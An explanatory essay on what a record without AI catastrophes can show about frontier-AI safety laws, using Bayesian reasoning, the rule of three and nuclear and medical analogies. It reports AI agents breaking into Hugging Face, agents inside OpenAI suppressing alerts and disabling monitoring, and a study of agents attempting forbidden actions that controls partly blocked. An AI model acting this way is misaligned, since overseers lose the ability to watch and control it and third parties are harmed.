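# Why the absence of AI catastrophes cannot show that AI safety regulation works

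## What is being claimed when someone says AI safety rules are working, or were never needed?

AI safety regulation requires the companies that build the most powerful AI models to guard against large-scale harm. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, California passed a law on the most advanced models in September 2025, and New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. Lawmakers were thinking of disasters such as a terrorist building a biological weapon with a model's help, or a model breaking into computer systems with nobody in control of it. Nothing on that scale has happened. Some people take this as a sign that the precautions are working, and others suspect that the danger was always exaggerated.

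### What the laws count as a catastrophe

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, covers "frontier models", meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The law defines a "catastrophic risk" rather than a catastrophe. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will contribute materially to a single incident involving either the "death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people" or more than $1 billion in property damage and losses (AGORA's unofficial copy, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

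Besides size, the test requires the model to have done at least one of the following: given expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it; or escaped the control of its developer or user.

This definition excludes many harms. A fall in share prices, however large, does not count as lost property. Harm from information that anyone could have found elsewhere in much the same form is also excluded. Victims of ten thousand separate AI-assisted frauds that together cost two billion dollars might well call that a catastrophe, but it would probably not qualify, because the damage must come from a single incident.

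The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same threshold ("more than fifty people", "more than one billion dollars") and the same list of conduct as California's law, but a shorter reporting deadline and higher penalties for repeat violations. A developer in California has 15 days to report a serious incident and faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. In New York it will have 72 hours, and will face penalties of up to $3 million for each repeat violation.

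The EU AI Act uses the term "systemic risk" and sets no threshold of deaths or financial damage for it. The term means a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models that has a significant impact on the European market, because of the models' reach or because of foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The accompanying Code of Practice, which companies may use to show that they comply, is more concrete. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) lists the Code's four categories: weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, sophisticated cyberattacks and harmful manipulation of human behaviour. The American state laws have no equivalent of the manipulation category, so a European regulator could treat an event as a systemic risk that had materialised even if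 it would not count as a catastrophe under California law.

Zhang and colleagues expect an AI catastrophe, as they use the term, to involve at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars of damage. They note that this fits SB 53 and the most severe tier in China's plan for natural disasters. "Catastrophe" can therefore roughly mean a single event with mass casualties or at least about a billion dollars of damage, and a "quiet record" can mean a period without one.

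### How long the rules have applied

| Rule | Duties begin | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models with systemic risk | 2 August 2025 | Fines possible from 2 August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Civil penalties from the same date |
| White House accord | September 2026 | None: the commitments are voluntary |
| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Civil penalties from the same date |
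| Illinois SB 315 | 1 January 2027 | Civil penalties from the same date; independent audits from 1 January 2028 |

The European dates are those in the Act as the EU adopted it in 2024. Providers whose models were already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. As of early December 2026, one US law with a catastrophe threshold is in force, and it took effect eleven months ago.

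New York is still preparing to enforce its law. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the state announced its enforcement team on 17 November and that large developers have until 1 January to register. Illinois Governor J.B. Pritzker signed his state's law only in July, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). It is the only one of the three state laws that requires annual outside audits, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that these do not start until 2028. Congress has passed nothing comparable, though Bullis (2026) counted dozens of bills in mid-September in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*.

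China has the longest record. Since August 2023 it has required security assessments before companies release certain public-facing AI services. But Zhang and colleagues judge that the Chinese measures mainly target content and ordinary security problems, so the three years without a catastrophe there did not test rules designed to prevent one.

The kind of rule matters as much as its age. SB 53 does not ban any model. It requires a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document describing how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. The developer must also report critical incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and it may not mislead the public about the danger. Such a law prevents a catastrophe only if the duty to publish, or the fear of a penalty, leads a company to take a precaution it would otherwise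 have skipped, and that precaution stops an event that would otherwise have occurred. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. That is a reason to prefer this kind of law whether or not it has prevented anything yet. The California legislature was also modest about what the law could do, writing in the statute that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care".

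Outsiders can see little of how the chain is working. Incident reports under SB 53 are exempt from California's public records law, and the first anonymised summary is not due until 2027. In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaching SB 53 with a new model release. OpenAI disputed the accusation (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). A company can break the law without causing a disaster, so a year without a catastrophe does not show that companies complied.

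### Whether any event has crossed the line

No publicly known event had reached either threshold by early December 2026. The most similar event was the July attack in which OpenAI's experimental agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little human direction) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. SB 53 describes this kind of conduct, a cyberattack by software that has evaded its developer's control. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports Hugging Face's account that the intruders reached five customer datasets, and OpenAI's that the incident did not affect customer data. Neither company reported deaths or injuries, and the harm was far below a billion dollars in property damage.

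In November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued over the attack under the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance, the legal doctrine against interfering with rights that a community shares. These claims do not depend on the threshold. But the attack took place while SB 53 was in force, and the frameworks that SB 53 requires must cover the risk that a model used inside the company will get around oversight. Anyone who credits the law with the absence of catastrophes has to account for the July attack.

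### Two arguments from the quiet

In *AI Isn’t That Dangerous*, SE Gyges (2026), who writes the newsletter *Very Sane AI*, set out in late November to calm people who had started to fear that AI would bring down the power grid. Gyges argues that the July attack happened because companies had left expensive systems running without watching them, and that the remedy is to make people watch, as airlines, pharmacists, banks and power plants do. Gyges writes that companies now mostly do so "even without the law making them", and that there has been one big incident "and no big ones since, and that's why".

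This view credits voluntary care, prompted by one very public embarrassment, and not the law. There is some evidence that the care is real, but also that it is patchy. Xinhua lists more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and extra monitoring among OpenAI's changes after July. However, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's disclosure in the autumn that agents inside the company had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring.

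Showing that the companies' care caused the lack of incidents is harder. If July saw the only big incident, as Gyges counts it, then the months before July had none either, even though companies were watching less closely. The four months without a big incident after the change don't look very different from the months before it. Gyges may still be right about the cause, but the record alone can't establish it.

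Gyges also concludes that "we're probably almost out of the woods" on hacking in general, because "nothing very bad has happened" in the little over six months since AI became an essential tool in computer security. The essay has other reasons for this conclusion. An AI that can find a flaw to exploit it can also find it to repair it, and more people and money go into repairing flaws than exploiting them. Operators of essential equipment also generally keep it off the internet. These would be reasons to expect safety even if no time had passed, and they need a separate answer. But the essay also describes security staff as overworked and stressed from fixing so many flaws at once. If their effort is part of why nothing very bad has happened, the six months are poor evidence that the danger was small. Gyges would presumably reply that a repaired flaw stays repaired, so the effort is needed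 only once.

Marc Hyden's *Is AI doomsday another bust?* is an opinion piece published in September 2026 by the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government. It opens with failed predictions of the end of the world: the 2012 date that people read into the Mayan calendar, and an apocalypse that the climate activist Greta Thunberg "seemed to forecast" for 2023. Hyden presents fear of AI as the latest of these. He does not say that AI is harmless, and he leaves readers to decide whether to believe President Trump, who called the idea of an AI takeover a hoax, or the AI industry, some of whose leaders had asked for more regulation. He writes that "Companies can and should feel free to self-regulate", and argues that heavy legislation would deprive the United States of medicines, growth and its lead over China.

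A long list of failed prophecies is a fair reason to be slow to believe the next one, but how much it says about AI depends on how similar the warnings are. The AI warnings that Hyden quotes differ from the Mayan date because their deadlines have not passed. Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at the AI company Anthropic, warned in September 2026 that things could be out of control by the end of 2027. A colleague put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. Someone who says that can still think it probably won't happen, and a quiet autumn in 2026 doesn't contradict it. Hyden also mentions, as evidence that companies already take care, that Anthropic caught foreign adversaries trying to use its technology to build weapons. That example suggests that people are actively preventing some harms, which the Mayan comparison leaves out, since nobody had to prevent the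 end of the world in 2012.

### Three explanations for one record

Both arguments depend on how likely a catastrophe would have been over the same months without the precautions, which neither writer states. The *baseline risk* is the yearly chance of a catastrophe without the rules, and the *remaining risk* is the yearly chance with the rules in force. A rule works to the extent that it makes the remaining risk lower than the baseline risk.

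Suppose a family pays an electrician to rewire an old house and then goes a year without a fire. Perhaps the old wiring was dangerous and the electrician fixed it. Perhaps the old wiring was sound and the family wasted its money. Or perhaps the wiring was dangerous, the electrician botched the job, and a fire has not started yet. A year without a fire is consistent with all three explanations.

The same three explanations are possible for AI. The rules may be *effective*, meaning the baseline risk was high and they cut it. They may be *unnecessary*, because the baseline risk was low anyway. Or we may have been *lucky*, because the risk is high even with the rules in force but no catastrophe has happened yet. Real cases can fall in between. For example, a rule might halve a moderate risk but leave enough that luck also played a part. Someone who says the rules are working is claiming that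 the baseline risk was high and the remaining risk is low. Someone who says they were never needed is claiming only that the baseline risk was low. Both claims depend on what would have happened without the rules, but the record shows only what did happen.

Both claims compare what happened with what would have happened over the same period without the rules, which historians and statisticians call the *counterfactual*. Nobody can observe the counterfactual, such as California in 2026 without SB 53.

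With AI, it is also hard to say exactly which precautions we are imagining away. Without the statute, companies would still have had their own safety policies. Zhang and colleagues date the first of these, Anthropic's, to September 2023 and count twelve companies with published policies by December 2025, before SB 53 took effect. The California legislature itself found in the statute that the major developers had already made such frameworks an industry practice. If we imagine that companies had taken no voluntary precautions either, the hypothetical 2026 becomes much more dangerous. So one can consistently hold that precautions have been effective and that the law was unnecessary, which is close to what both Gyges and Hyden conclude.

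That position depends on companies continuing to take care voluntarily when no law requires it, and the evidence that they will is mixed. Twenty companies signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, but Zhang and colleagues report that eight of them did not publish the safety frameworks they had promised. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development of a model if its safety measures proved inadequate, arguing that one company cannot solve a collective problem alone. SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its published framework, but the developer can rewrite the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

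## How far should a quiet record change our minds?

Although nobody can observe what would have happened without regulation, the quiet record is still some evidence. A year without a catastrophe should shift our beliefs towards the explanations that make such a year more probable. Bayes' rule, a formula from probability theory, gives the size of the shift.

### Bayes' rule

The rule comes from an essay by the British cleric Thomas Bayes, published in 1764 after his death. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) illustrates it with American death figures. About 2.4 million of the 275 million Americans alive on 1 January 2000 died during that year, so an American picked at random had a 0.9 percent chance of dying. If we learn that the person was 75 or older, the chance rises to 8.2 percent, because 1.36 million of the 16.6 million people of that age died.

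Bayes' rule gives the same answer, and it also works when nobody can count the cases. It starts with the odds before the news, which were 2.4 million deaths to 272.6 million survivors, or about 1 to 114. The next step is to work out how many times more likely the news is if the person died than if they survived. Of those who died, 57 percent were 75 or older, compared with 5.6 percent of those who survived, a ratio of about ten. Multiplying the odds by that ratio gives roughly 1 to 11, or a probability of 8.2 percent.

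In statistics, the *likelihood* of an explanation is the probability of the observation if that explanation is true. Dividing one likelihood by another gives the likelihood ratio, which was ten here. The rule is then that the new odds equal the old odds times this ratio.

It is easy to confuse a likelihood, which is how probable the evidence would be if an explanation were true, with the probability that the explanation is true. For example, 57 percent of the Americans who died were old, but only 8 percent of old Americans died. Similarly, a quiet year would be very probable if the rules worked, but a quiet year doesn't necessarily make it very probable that they do.

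### Why the baseline risk drops out

If *r* is the remaining risk, the chance of getting through one year under the rules without a catastrophe is 1 − *r*. If the risk is the same every year, and one year's outcome does not affect the next, the chance of *T* quiet years in a row is (1 − *r*)^*T*. The baseline risk does not appear in this formula, because once the rules are in force the chance of a catastrophe is the remaining risk, whatever it would have been without them. If the risk changes from year to year, we multiply the chances for each year instead, and the baseline risk still does not appear.

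If two explanations imply the same remaining risk, a quiet record is equally likely under both. The likelihood ratio between them is therefore 1, so the record does not change their relative odds.

The following numbers are purely illustrative, and nobody has measured any of them for AI.

| Explanation | Baseline risk | Remaining risk | Chance of three quiet years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective | 10% | 1% | 97% |
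| Unnecessary | 1% | 1% | 97% |
| Lucky | 10% | 10% | 73% |

If each explanation starts with a probability of one third, the probability of "effective" after three quiet years is its likelihood divided by the sum of all three likelihoods, or 0.97 / (0.97 + 0.97 + 0.73), which is about 36 percent. The same calculation gives the rest of this table.

| What happens under the rules | Effective | Unnecessary | Lucky |
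|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing known yet | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Three quiet years | 36% | 36% | 27% |
| Twenty quiet years | 47% | 47% | 7% |
| A catastrophe in the first year | 8% | 8% | 83% |

Twenty quiet years raise the probability that the remaining risk is low (the sum of the first two columns) from 67 to 93 percent. But "effective" and "unnecessary" are still equally probable after twenty years, and would be after two hundred. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* describes evidence in general as supporting a hypothesis by undermining its competitors, and a quiet record undermines only "lucky."

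This helps to explain why people who disagree about regulation can both feel that events are proving them right. A sceptic who starts out 60 percent confident that the rules are unnecessary, and gives 20 percent to each of the other explanations, will be 63 percent confident after three quiet years. A supporter who starts out 60 percent confident that the rules are effective will also move to 63 percent. Both have reasoned correctly, yet the sceptic still thinks the rules are three times as likely to be unnecessary as effective, and the supporter still thinks the reverse.

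Engineers face a similar difficulty when they try to certify a machine that has not yet failed. According to *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a study of self-driving cars, conclusions drawn from a record with no failures are "seriously sensitive" to the starting assumptions.

### One disaster outweighs many quiet years

In this example, a catastrophe in the first year would raise the probability of "lucky" from 33 to 83 percent, while a quiet first year would lower it only to 31 percent. Each quiet year divides the odds of "lucky" against "effective" by 1.1, and a catastrophe multiplies them by ten, so it takes about 24 quiet years to offset one catastrophe. Twenty quiet years would bring the probability of "lucky" down to 7 percent, and a catastrophe in the twenty-first would raise it to 43 percent.

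The effect is lopsided because a quiet year is unsurprising. Before the first year, someone who gives the three explanations equal odds should put the chance of a catastrophe that year at 4 percent, the average of 1, 1 and 10. There is a 96 percent chance that the probability of "lucky" will fall by about two points and a 4 percent chance that it will rise by fifty. Weighted by their chances, the two changes balance exactly, because anyone who could predict which way the evidence would move them on average should already have moved.

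Even a catastrophe would not help us choose between "effective" and "unnecessary", because each would then have a probability of 8 percent. Nor would it refute "effective", which already allows for a 1 percent risk. It could refute only the stronger claim that the rules make a catastrophe impossible. *From Hume to Jaynes* (2025), a paper on inductive reasoning, explains that a single failure refutes the hypothesis that something never fails, however many successes came before, because that hypothesis gives any failure a probability of zero.

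In *Bayesian Estimation of Core-Melt Probability*, Lewis (1984) started from the Rasmussen study, an official American study of reactor safety, and treated the fact that no commercial reactor core had yet melted as a single piece of evidence. The average estimate of the risk fell by a factor of between two and four, though Lewis wrote that the purpose was to illustrate the procedure, not to argue for the lower figure. Much of a fall like this comes from giving less weight to the highest estimates, because a quiet record counts most heavily against them. In *Core-Melt Probability Update* (Lewis, 1988), the estimate keeps falling as experience without a melt accumulates, until the first melt.

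The length of America's melt-free reactor record depends on what counts as a melt. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* states that the Pennsylvania reactor partially melted down in March 1979, although the small release of radiation had no detectable health effects. The public did not learn until 1985 that uranium fuel had melted. The Los Angeles Times' *70% of TMI Core Melted in Accident, Scientist Estimates* reported a government scientist's estimate that as much as 70 percent of the core material had melted. Lewis's 1988 paper defines a melt as "core on the floor", so its melt-free American record leaves out Three Mile Island, which would have ended that record nine years earlier under a looser definition.

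Fifty deaths from an AI catastrophe could hardly stay hidden for six years. But the legal definitions also require the model to have contributed materially, and investigators might need years to establish that for, say, a disease outbreak. A quiet record therefore means only that nobody has yet traced a catastrophe to AI.

Reactors also show how quickly accidents can overturn an optimistic estimate. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2012), in *How did Fukushima-Daiichi core meltdown change the probability of nuclear accidents?*, quote an American industry figure of about one core meltdown in 50,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). They count ten meltdowns worldwide in about 14,500 reactor-years, or one in 1,450. If the industry's figure had been correct for all those reactor-years, the probability of ten or more meltdowns would have been about one in a trillion.

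The comparison is a little unfair, since the figure described American plants in the 2000s and most of the accidents happened in the early decades. But *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (Raju, 2014) found that the accident record rules out the industry's analyses at a very high level of confidence, and that this conclusion holds under any reasonable allowance for varying safety standards. Raju also considered India, whose operating record was too short to support a strong conclusion. A short clean record therefore could not establish very low estimates, even though a handful of accidents was enough to discredit them.

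### The years before the rules

We can learn something about the baseline risk from the years before the rules existed. In those years the chance of avoiding a catastrophe was 1 minus the baseline risk, so the three explanations no longer tie in the same way.

Suppose the three years before the rules were quiet, as well as the three years after. Under "effective", the probability of this record is 0.9³ × 0.99³, or 71 percent, because the first three years were dangerous. It is 0.99⁶, or 94 percent, under "unnecessary" and 0.9⁶, or 53 percent, under "lucky". Starting from equal odds, the updated probabilities are about 32 percent for "effective", 43 for "unnecessary" and 24 for "lucky". A record that is quiet throughout therefore slightly favours the view that the rules were unnecessary.

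If a catastrophe had happened in one of the three earlier years, the same calculation would put the probability of "effective" at 53 percent, "unnecessary" at 6 percent and "lucky" at 40 percent. Laws passed in response to a disaster often have this kind of record, but the AI laws do not, because they came before any disaster.

Supporters of the laws can reasonably reply that the relevant baseline is the risk today's AI would pose without rules, and that earlier systems were much weaker. A chatbot that could not carry out a serious cyberattack would have left a quiet record whether or not its successors were dangerous. If the risk before the rules was 1 percent under every explanation, the earlier years favour none of them, and the probabilities return to 36 percent for "effective", 36 for "unnecessary" and 27 for "lucky". If the earlier risk was 4 percent rather than 10 under "effective"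 and "lucky", the probabilities are about 35, 39 and 26. The earlier years therefore favour "unnecessary" only to the extent that the old systems resembled the new ones.

Robot engineers have the same problem. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) points out that people normally redesign a robot after a catastrophic failure, which makes the failure data obsolete. The data on any one design will therefore usually contain no catastrophes, and the paper recommends drawing deliberately conservative conclusions from them.

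Escobar Rangel and Lévêque's reactor study shows that the effect of one accident on a risk estimate can depend heavily on whether we assume the risk is constant. When they assumed that the risk per reactor had stayed the same since the 1950s, the Fukushima accident of 2011 raised their estimate by only about 8 percent, because the early accidents had already made it high. When they allowed the risk to change over time and gave recent years more weight, Fukushima raised the estimate tenfold. Their data showed a falling accident rate, which supports the second method. Assuming a constant risk looks even less reasonable for AI, where a company may replace its best model several times a year.

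The reply also applies to later years, though. If a quiet 2023 is weak evidence about the dangers of 2026, then a quiet 2026 is weak evidence about the dangers of 2029, so supporters of the laws can't claim it as lasting proof of success.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that someone who reasons well by Bayes' rule and thinks disaster unlikely should not be able to predict that the next AI model will make them more worried. If they expect stronger systems, their current estimate of the risk should already reflect that. Likewise, a quiet year with systems that everyone expected to be manageable should do little to reassure us about later ones.

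### What else could have kept the record quiet

The baseline risk, meaning the risk without the rules, might be low because companies take care voluntarily, because they fear lawsuits, or because their models can't yet cause a catastrophe. If any of these keeps the risk low, the rules count as "unnecessary" even if the technology itself is dangerous.

Each of these causes predicts a quiet record as well as effective rules do. If we list them separately, alongside "effective" and "lucky", and give all five explanations a starting probability of 20 percent, three quiet years raise the probability of "effective" to only 21 percent. The more rival causes a person takes seriously, the less credit they can give the law on the basis of a quiet record alone.

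The safety policies that predate the laws show that companies were already exercising some caution. However, *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) observes that these policies implicitly assume that preventive measures will succeed, so they cover less of what happens when one fails.

Liability is a weaker explanation for the quiet. A company that could not pay for the damage it might cause, which lawyers call judgment-proof, has less reason to fear being sued. Insurers could in principle make up for this by demanding precautions from the companies they cover. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, found that insurance has significant potential to reduce harm from the most advanced AI, but concluded that realising it would take government intervention. Insurers are therefore unlikely to have been responsible for much of the quiet so far.

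Technical barriers are another possible explanation, and an experiment shows how they can make a system look safer than it is. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) measured how often AI agents attempted forbidden actions and how often those actions took effect. In one condition, Meta's Llama 3.1 model attempted a violation in 82 percent of cases and succeeded in 41 percent, because controls around the model blocked the rest. Counting only completed violations would have missed half of the attempts. With perfect controls, the same behaviour would have led to no completed violations until somebody removed the controls or the model found a way round them. Such barriers could come from the law or just as well from a company's ordinary security practice.

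Rules might also increase the risk, a possibility that the three explanations leave out. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows how this could happen in a mathematical model of two companies. One company builds a general-purpose AI and chooses how much to spend on making it safe. A second company adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening, and can spend more to make it safer. The two share the revenue. The regulator may set a minimum level of safety for either company or for both.

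If the legal safety minimum applies only to the company that adapts a product, the original developer can spend less on safety, knowing that the adapter will have to bring the product up to the minimum anyway. When that minimum is low, the finished product can end up less safe than it would have been with no regulation. In one numerical example with three adapters, a minimum for the adapters alone reduced safety for two of the three. A minimum for the developer alone raised safety slightly for all three, and minimums for both the developer and the adapters avoided the reductions.

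SB 53 regulates the developers of the most powerful AI models, so it is not the kind of rule that backfires here. The model also simplifies safety to a single number that companies choose, and it does not estimate the chance of a disaster. But it gives a reason to take seriously the possibility that rules could backfire, and a quiet record would be a poor way to detect this. Suppose that rules doubled the yearly risk from 1 to 2 percent. Three quiet years would still have a probability of 94 percent, compared with 97 percent if the rules had done nothing. Over twenty years, the figures would be 67 and 82 percent, still too close to settle the matter.

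### Is absence of evidence evidence of absence?

People who think the danger is real often answer the quiet record with a slogan, "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence". The slogan has a precise and sensible use in medicine. Altman and Bland (1995) used it as the title of a paper criticising doctors who took a trial that found no significant difference between two treatments as proof that there was none. They describe a trial of two treatments for internal bleeding that enrolled 100 patients when the calculations called for 1,800. It had a 5 percent chance of detecting the difference the researchers were looking for. The researchers still declared the treatments equally effective, although their results were compatible with a gap of up to 20 percentage points in cure rates.

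Altman and Bland also objected to using "there is no evidence" as an excuse for inaction when public health is at stake. Their point is about how to act when evidence is thin, and it holds whichever side that evidence favors.

Taken literally, though, the slogan is wrong. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, in a passage quoted by Econlib, argued that "absence of evidence is always evidence of absence". If seeing a sign would make a hypothesis more probable, then not seeing it must make the hypothesis less probable, for the same reason that the good and bad news about "lucky" had to balance. How much less depends on how likely the sign was. In Yudkowsky's example, few animals become fossils, so the lack of a fossil from some species is very weak evidence that the species never existed.

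The philosopher Elliott Sober argues in *Intelligent Design and Probability Reasoning* that "the evidence relation is essentially comparative": an observation can favour one hypothesis over another, but it can't confirm or disconfirm a hypothesis on its own, unless the hypothesis leaves nothing to chance. Whether a quiet record is evidence that the rules work therefore depends on the alternative. If the alternative is that the rules don't work and we have been lucky, the record is evidence for effective rules, weak at first and stronger with time. If the alternative is that the rules were unnecessary because no catastrophe would have happened anyway, the record is no evidence at all, because both hypotheses make it equally probable. Most of the political argument is about this second comparison.

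Sober's other thesis is that a hypothesis can make an observation very improbable without being improbable itself. This differs from ordinary logic, where a hypothesis is false if it implies that something will happen and that thing doesn't happen. If the yearly risk is 10 percent, the chance of twenty quiet years is 12 percent, but that alone does not make the "lucky" explanation unlikely. Someone who began 95 percent sure of it, and split the rest between the other two explanations, would still be 74 percent sure after the twenty years.

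Years without a catastrophe are much stronger evidence against a very high remaining risk than against a moderate one. If the yearly risk were 80 percent, three quiet years would have a probability of less than 1 percent, so observing them would multiply the odds favouring a 1 percent risk over an 80 percent one by about 120. The same three years would multiply the odds favouring a 1 percent risk over a 10 percent one by only 1.3. Ruling out still lower risks takes far longer, and the count would miss a catastrophe that left nobody to record it.

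Anyone who thought in January, when SB 53 took effect, that a catastrophe was as likely as not in 2026 should by now have lowered their estimate noticeably. A quiet year roughly doubles the odds that the annual risk is 1 percent rather than 50 percent. Someone who put the risk at 10 percent has much less reason to change their mind, because a quiet year multiplies the odds of a 1 percent risk against a 10 percent one by only 1.1.

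## How many quiet years would be enough?

Each quiet year shifts our beliefs a little, so a long enough run of them should settle how large the remaining risk is. The number of years needed depends on the standard of proof. At 95 percent confidence, a common standard in science, ruling out a yearly risk of 10 percent takes 29 quiet years, and ruling out a risk of 1 percent takes about 300.

### The rule of three

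As before, if the yearly risk is *p*, the chance of *n* quiet years in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. We can reject a value of *p* with 95 percent confidence if it would have produced such a clean record less than 5 percent of the time. The borderline value satisfies

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *np* is about 3 and *p* is about 3/*n*.

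*If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (Hanley and Lippman-Hand, 1983) explained this rule, known as the rule of three, to doctors. Its main example, later reworked in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002), concerns a contrast agent, a substance that makes scans easier to read. The standard agent causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. None of the first 167 patients given a new agent has such a reaction. By the rule of three, the new agent's risk could still be as high as 3/167, or 1.8 percent, which is twelve times the old risk. Even with the standard agent, there would be a 78 percent chance of seeing no serious reactions in 167 patients.

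Twelve years later, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded surgeons of this in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. They noted that during the boom in keyhole surgery, some of their colleagues were claiming series of operations with no deaths, or even no complications. They recommended keeping 3/*n* in mind as the "maximum risk", provided that *n* is above 30.

For AI, the rule means we would need about 300 quiet years to be 95 percent confident that the yearly risk is below 1 percent, and about 3,000 to be confident that it is below 0.1 percent. The approximation is inaccurate for very short records, but the original equation still works. Three quiet years rule out only yearly risks above 63 percent, and one quiet year rules out only those above 95 percent.

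These figures are confidence bounds, which give the largest risk that the record alone can't exclude. They don't mean that the risk really might be 95 percent. Most people have other reasons to think that the risk is far lower, and those reasons account for nearly all of their confidence.

### Showing that a rule made a difference

To show that a rule lowered the risk, we need to know the baseline risk. Suppose, generously, that we knew it was exactly 10 percent a year. If the rule had no effect, the chance of 29 straight years without a catastrophe would be 0.9^29, or 4.7 percent, so 29 years is the minimum needed to reject "no effect" at the usual 5 percent level.

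Now suppose that the rule does work, and halves the risk to 5 percent a year. The chance of 29 quiet years is then 0.95^29, or about 23 percent. The other 77 percent of the time, at least one catastrophe would occur, and the rule would fail the test even though it works. Statisticians call the chance of detecting a real effect the *power* of a test. Here it is about 23 percent, while researchers usually aim for at least 80 percent.

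| Baseline risk per year | Quiet years needed to reject "no effect" | Chance of that record if the rule halved the risk | Chance if the rule cut the risk to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 24% | 77% |
| 10% | 29 | 23% | 75% |
| 1% | 299 | 22% | 74% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 22% | 74% |

The power barely changes from row to row, because halving a small risk raises the chance of a clean record to roughly its square root, and the square root of 5 percent is 22 percent. The waiting time changes much more, and it depends on a baseline risk that we only assumed. If the baseline were really 1 percent a year, 29 quiet years would have a 75 percent chance of happening without any rule.

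We could relax the test by counting catastrophes instead of requiring that there be none. If the baseline risk were 10 percent a year, we would need roughly 180 years to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rule that halved it, and we would expect about nine catastrophes in that time.

Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, describe a small version of the problem in a hospital. After two serious incidents among about 500 feeding tubes, a rate of 0.4 percent, the hospital had a radiologist check the position of each new tube on an X-ray. The next 125 tubes caused no known complications. By the rule of three, the risk could still be as high as 2.4 percent, so the rule can't show any improvement. Quigley and colleagues consider the rule too pessimistic. They propose 2/(5*n*) as a best estimate after zero events, which gives 0.32 percent, and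 conclude that the check reduced the risk.

That conclusion looks too quick, because at the old rate there was about a 61 percent chance that 125 tubes in a row would go in safely without any X-ray check. The better reason to believe in the check is that a radiologist can see a misplaced tube on an X-ray. Defenders of an AI law would likewise do better to explain which dangerous act it stops, and how, than to count the quiet years since it passed.

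### What we believed beforehand

Winkler and colleagues think the rule of three ignores useful information. Doctors already knew something about contrast agents before they gave the new one to 167 patients, and a Bayesian analysis can include that knowledge in the *prior*, the probabilities a person assigns to different levels of risk before seeing the new data. Suppose the doctors expected the new agent to be about as risky as the old one and were 95 percent sure that it was less than five times as risky. After 167 patients without a reaction, their average estimate of the risk would be 0.022 percent, and they could be 95 percent sure that it was below 0.11 percent, whereas the rule of three gives a bound of 1.8 percent.

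Many analysts try to avoid this judgment by using a prior meant to express ignorance. Winkler and colleagues show that this fails when nothing has happened yet, because the standard "ignorant" priors disagree. After ten patients without an event, the 95 percent bound on the risk can be anywhere from almost zero to 24 percent, depending on which prior the analyst picks. All of these priors also give even odds that the risk is above 50 percent, which no doctor would believe of a contrast agent.

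Breitung and Maes (2015, *Estimating Event Probabilities using Zero Failure Data*) disagree in part. They favour the prior that treats every level of risk as equally likely, because it gives the best intervals on average. With that prior, the estimated probability of failure after *n* trials without one is 1/(*n* + 2). They were studying gas pipelines, where somebody had called the safety of the joints at a Canadian site "absolute" because none had ever failed. The choice of prior hardly matters with thousands of joints, but after one quiet year of AI regulation the same formula would put the yearly risk of a catastrophe at one in three, almost entirely because of the prior.

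People who start with different beliefs about AI risk can still disagree after decades without a catastrophe. Suppose a sceptic's prior is equivalent to having seen one catastrophe in 100 years, and a worried observer's is equivalent to having seen one in ten. Their initial estimates of the risk are 1 and 10 percent a year. After three quiet years these fall to 0.97 and 7.7 percent, and after thirty, to 0.77 and 2.5 percent. The two roughly agree only after about 300 quiet years, at 0.25 and 0.32 percent.

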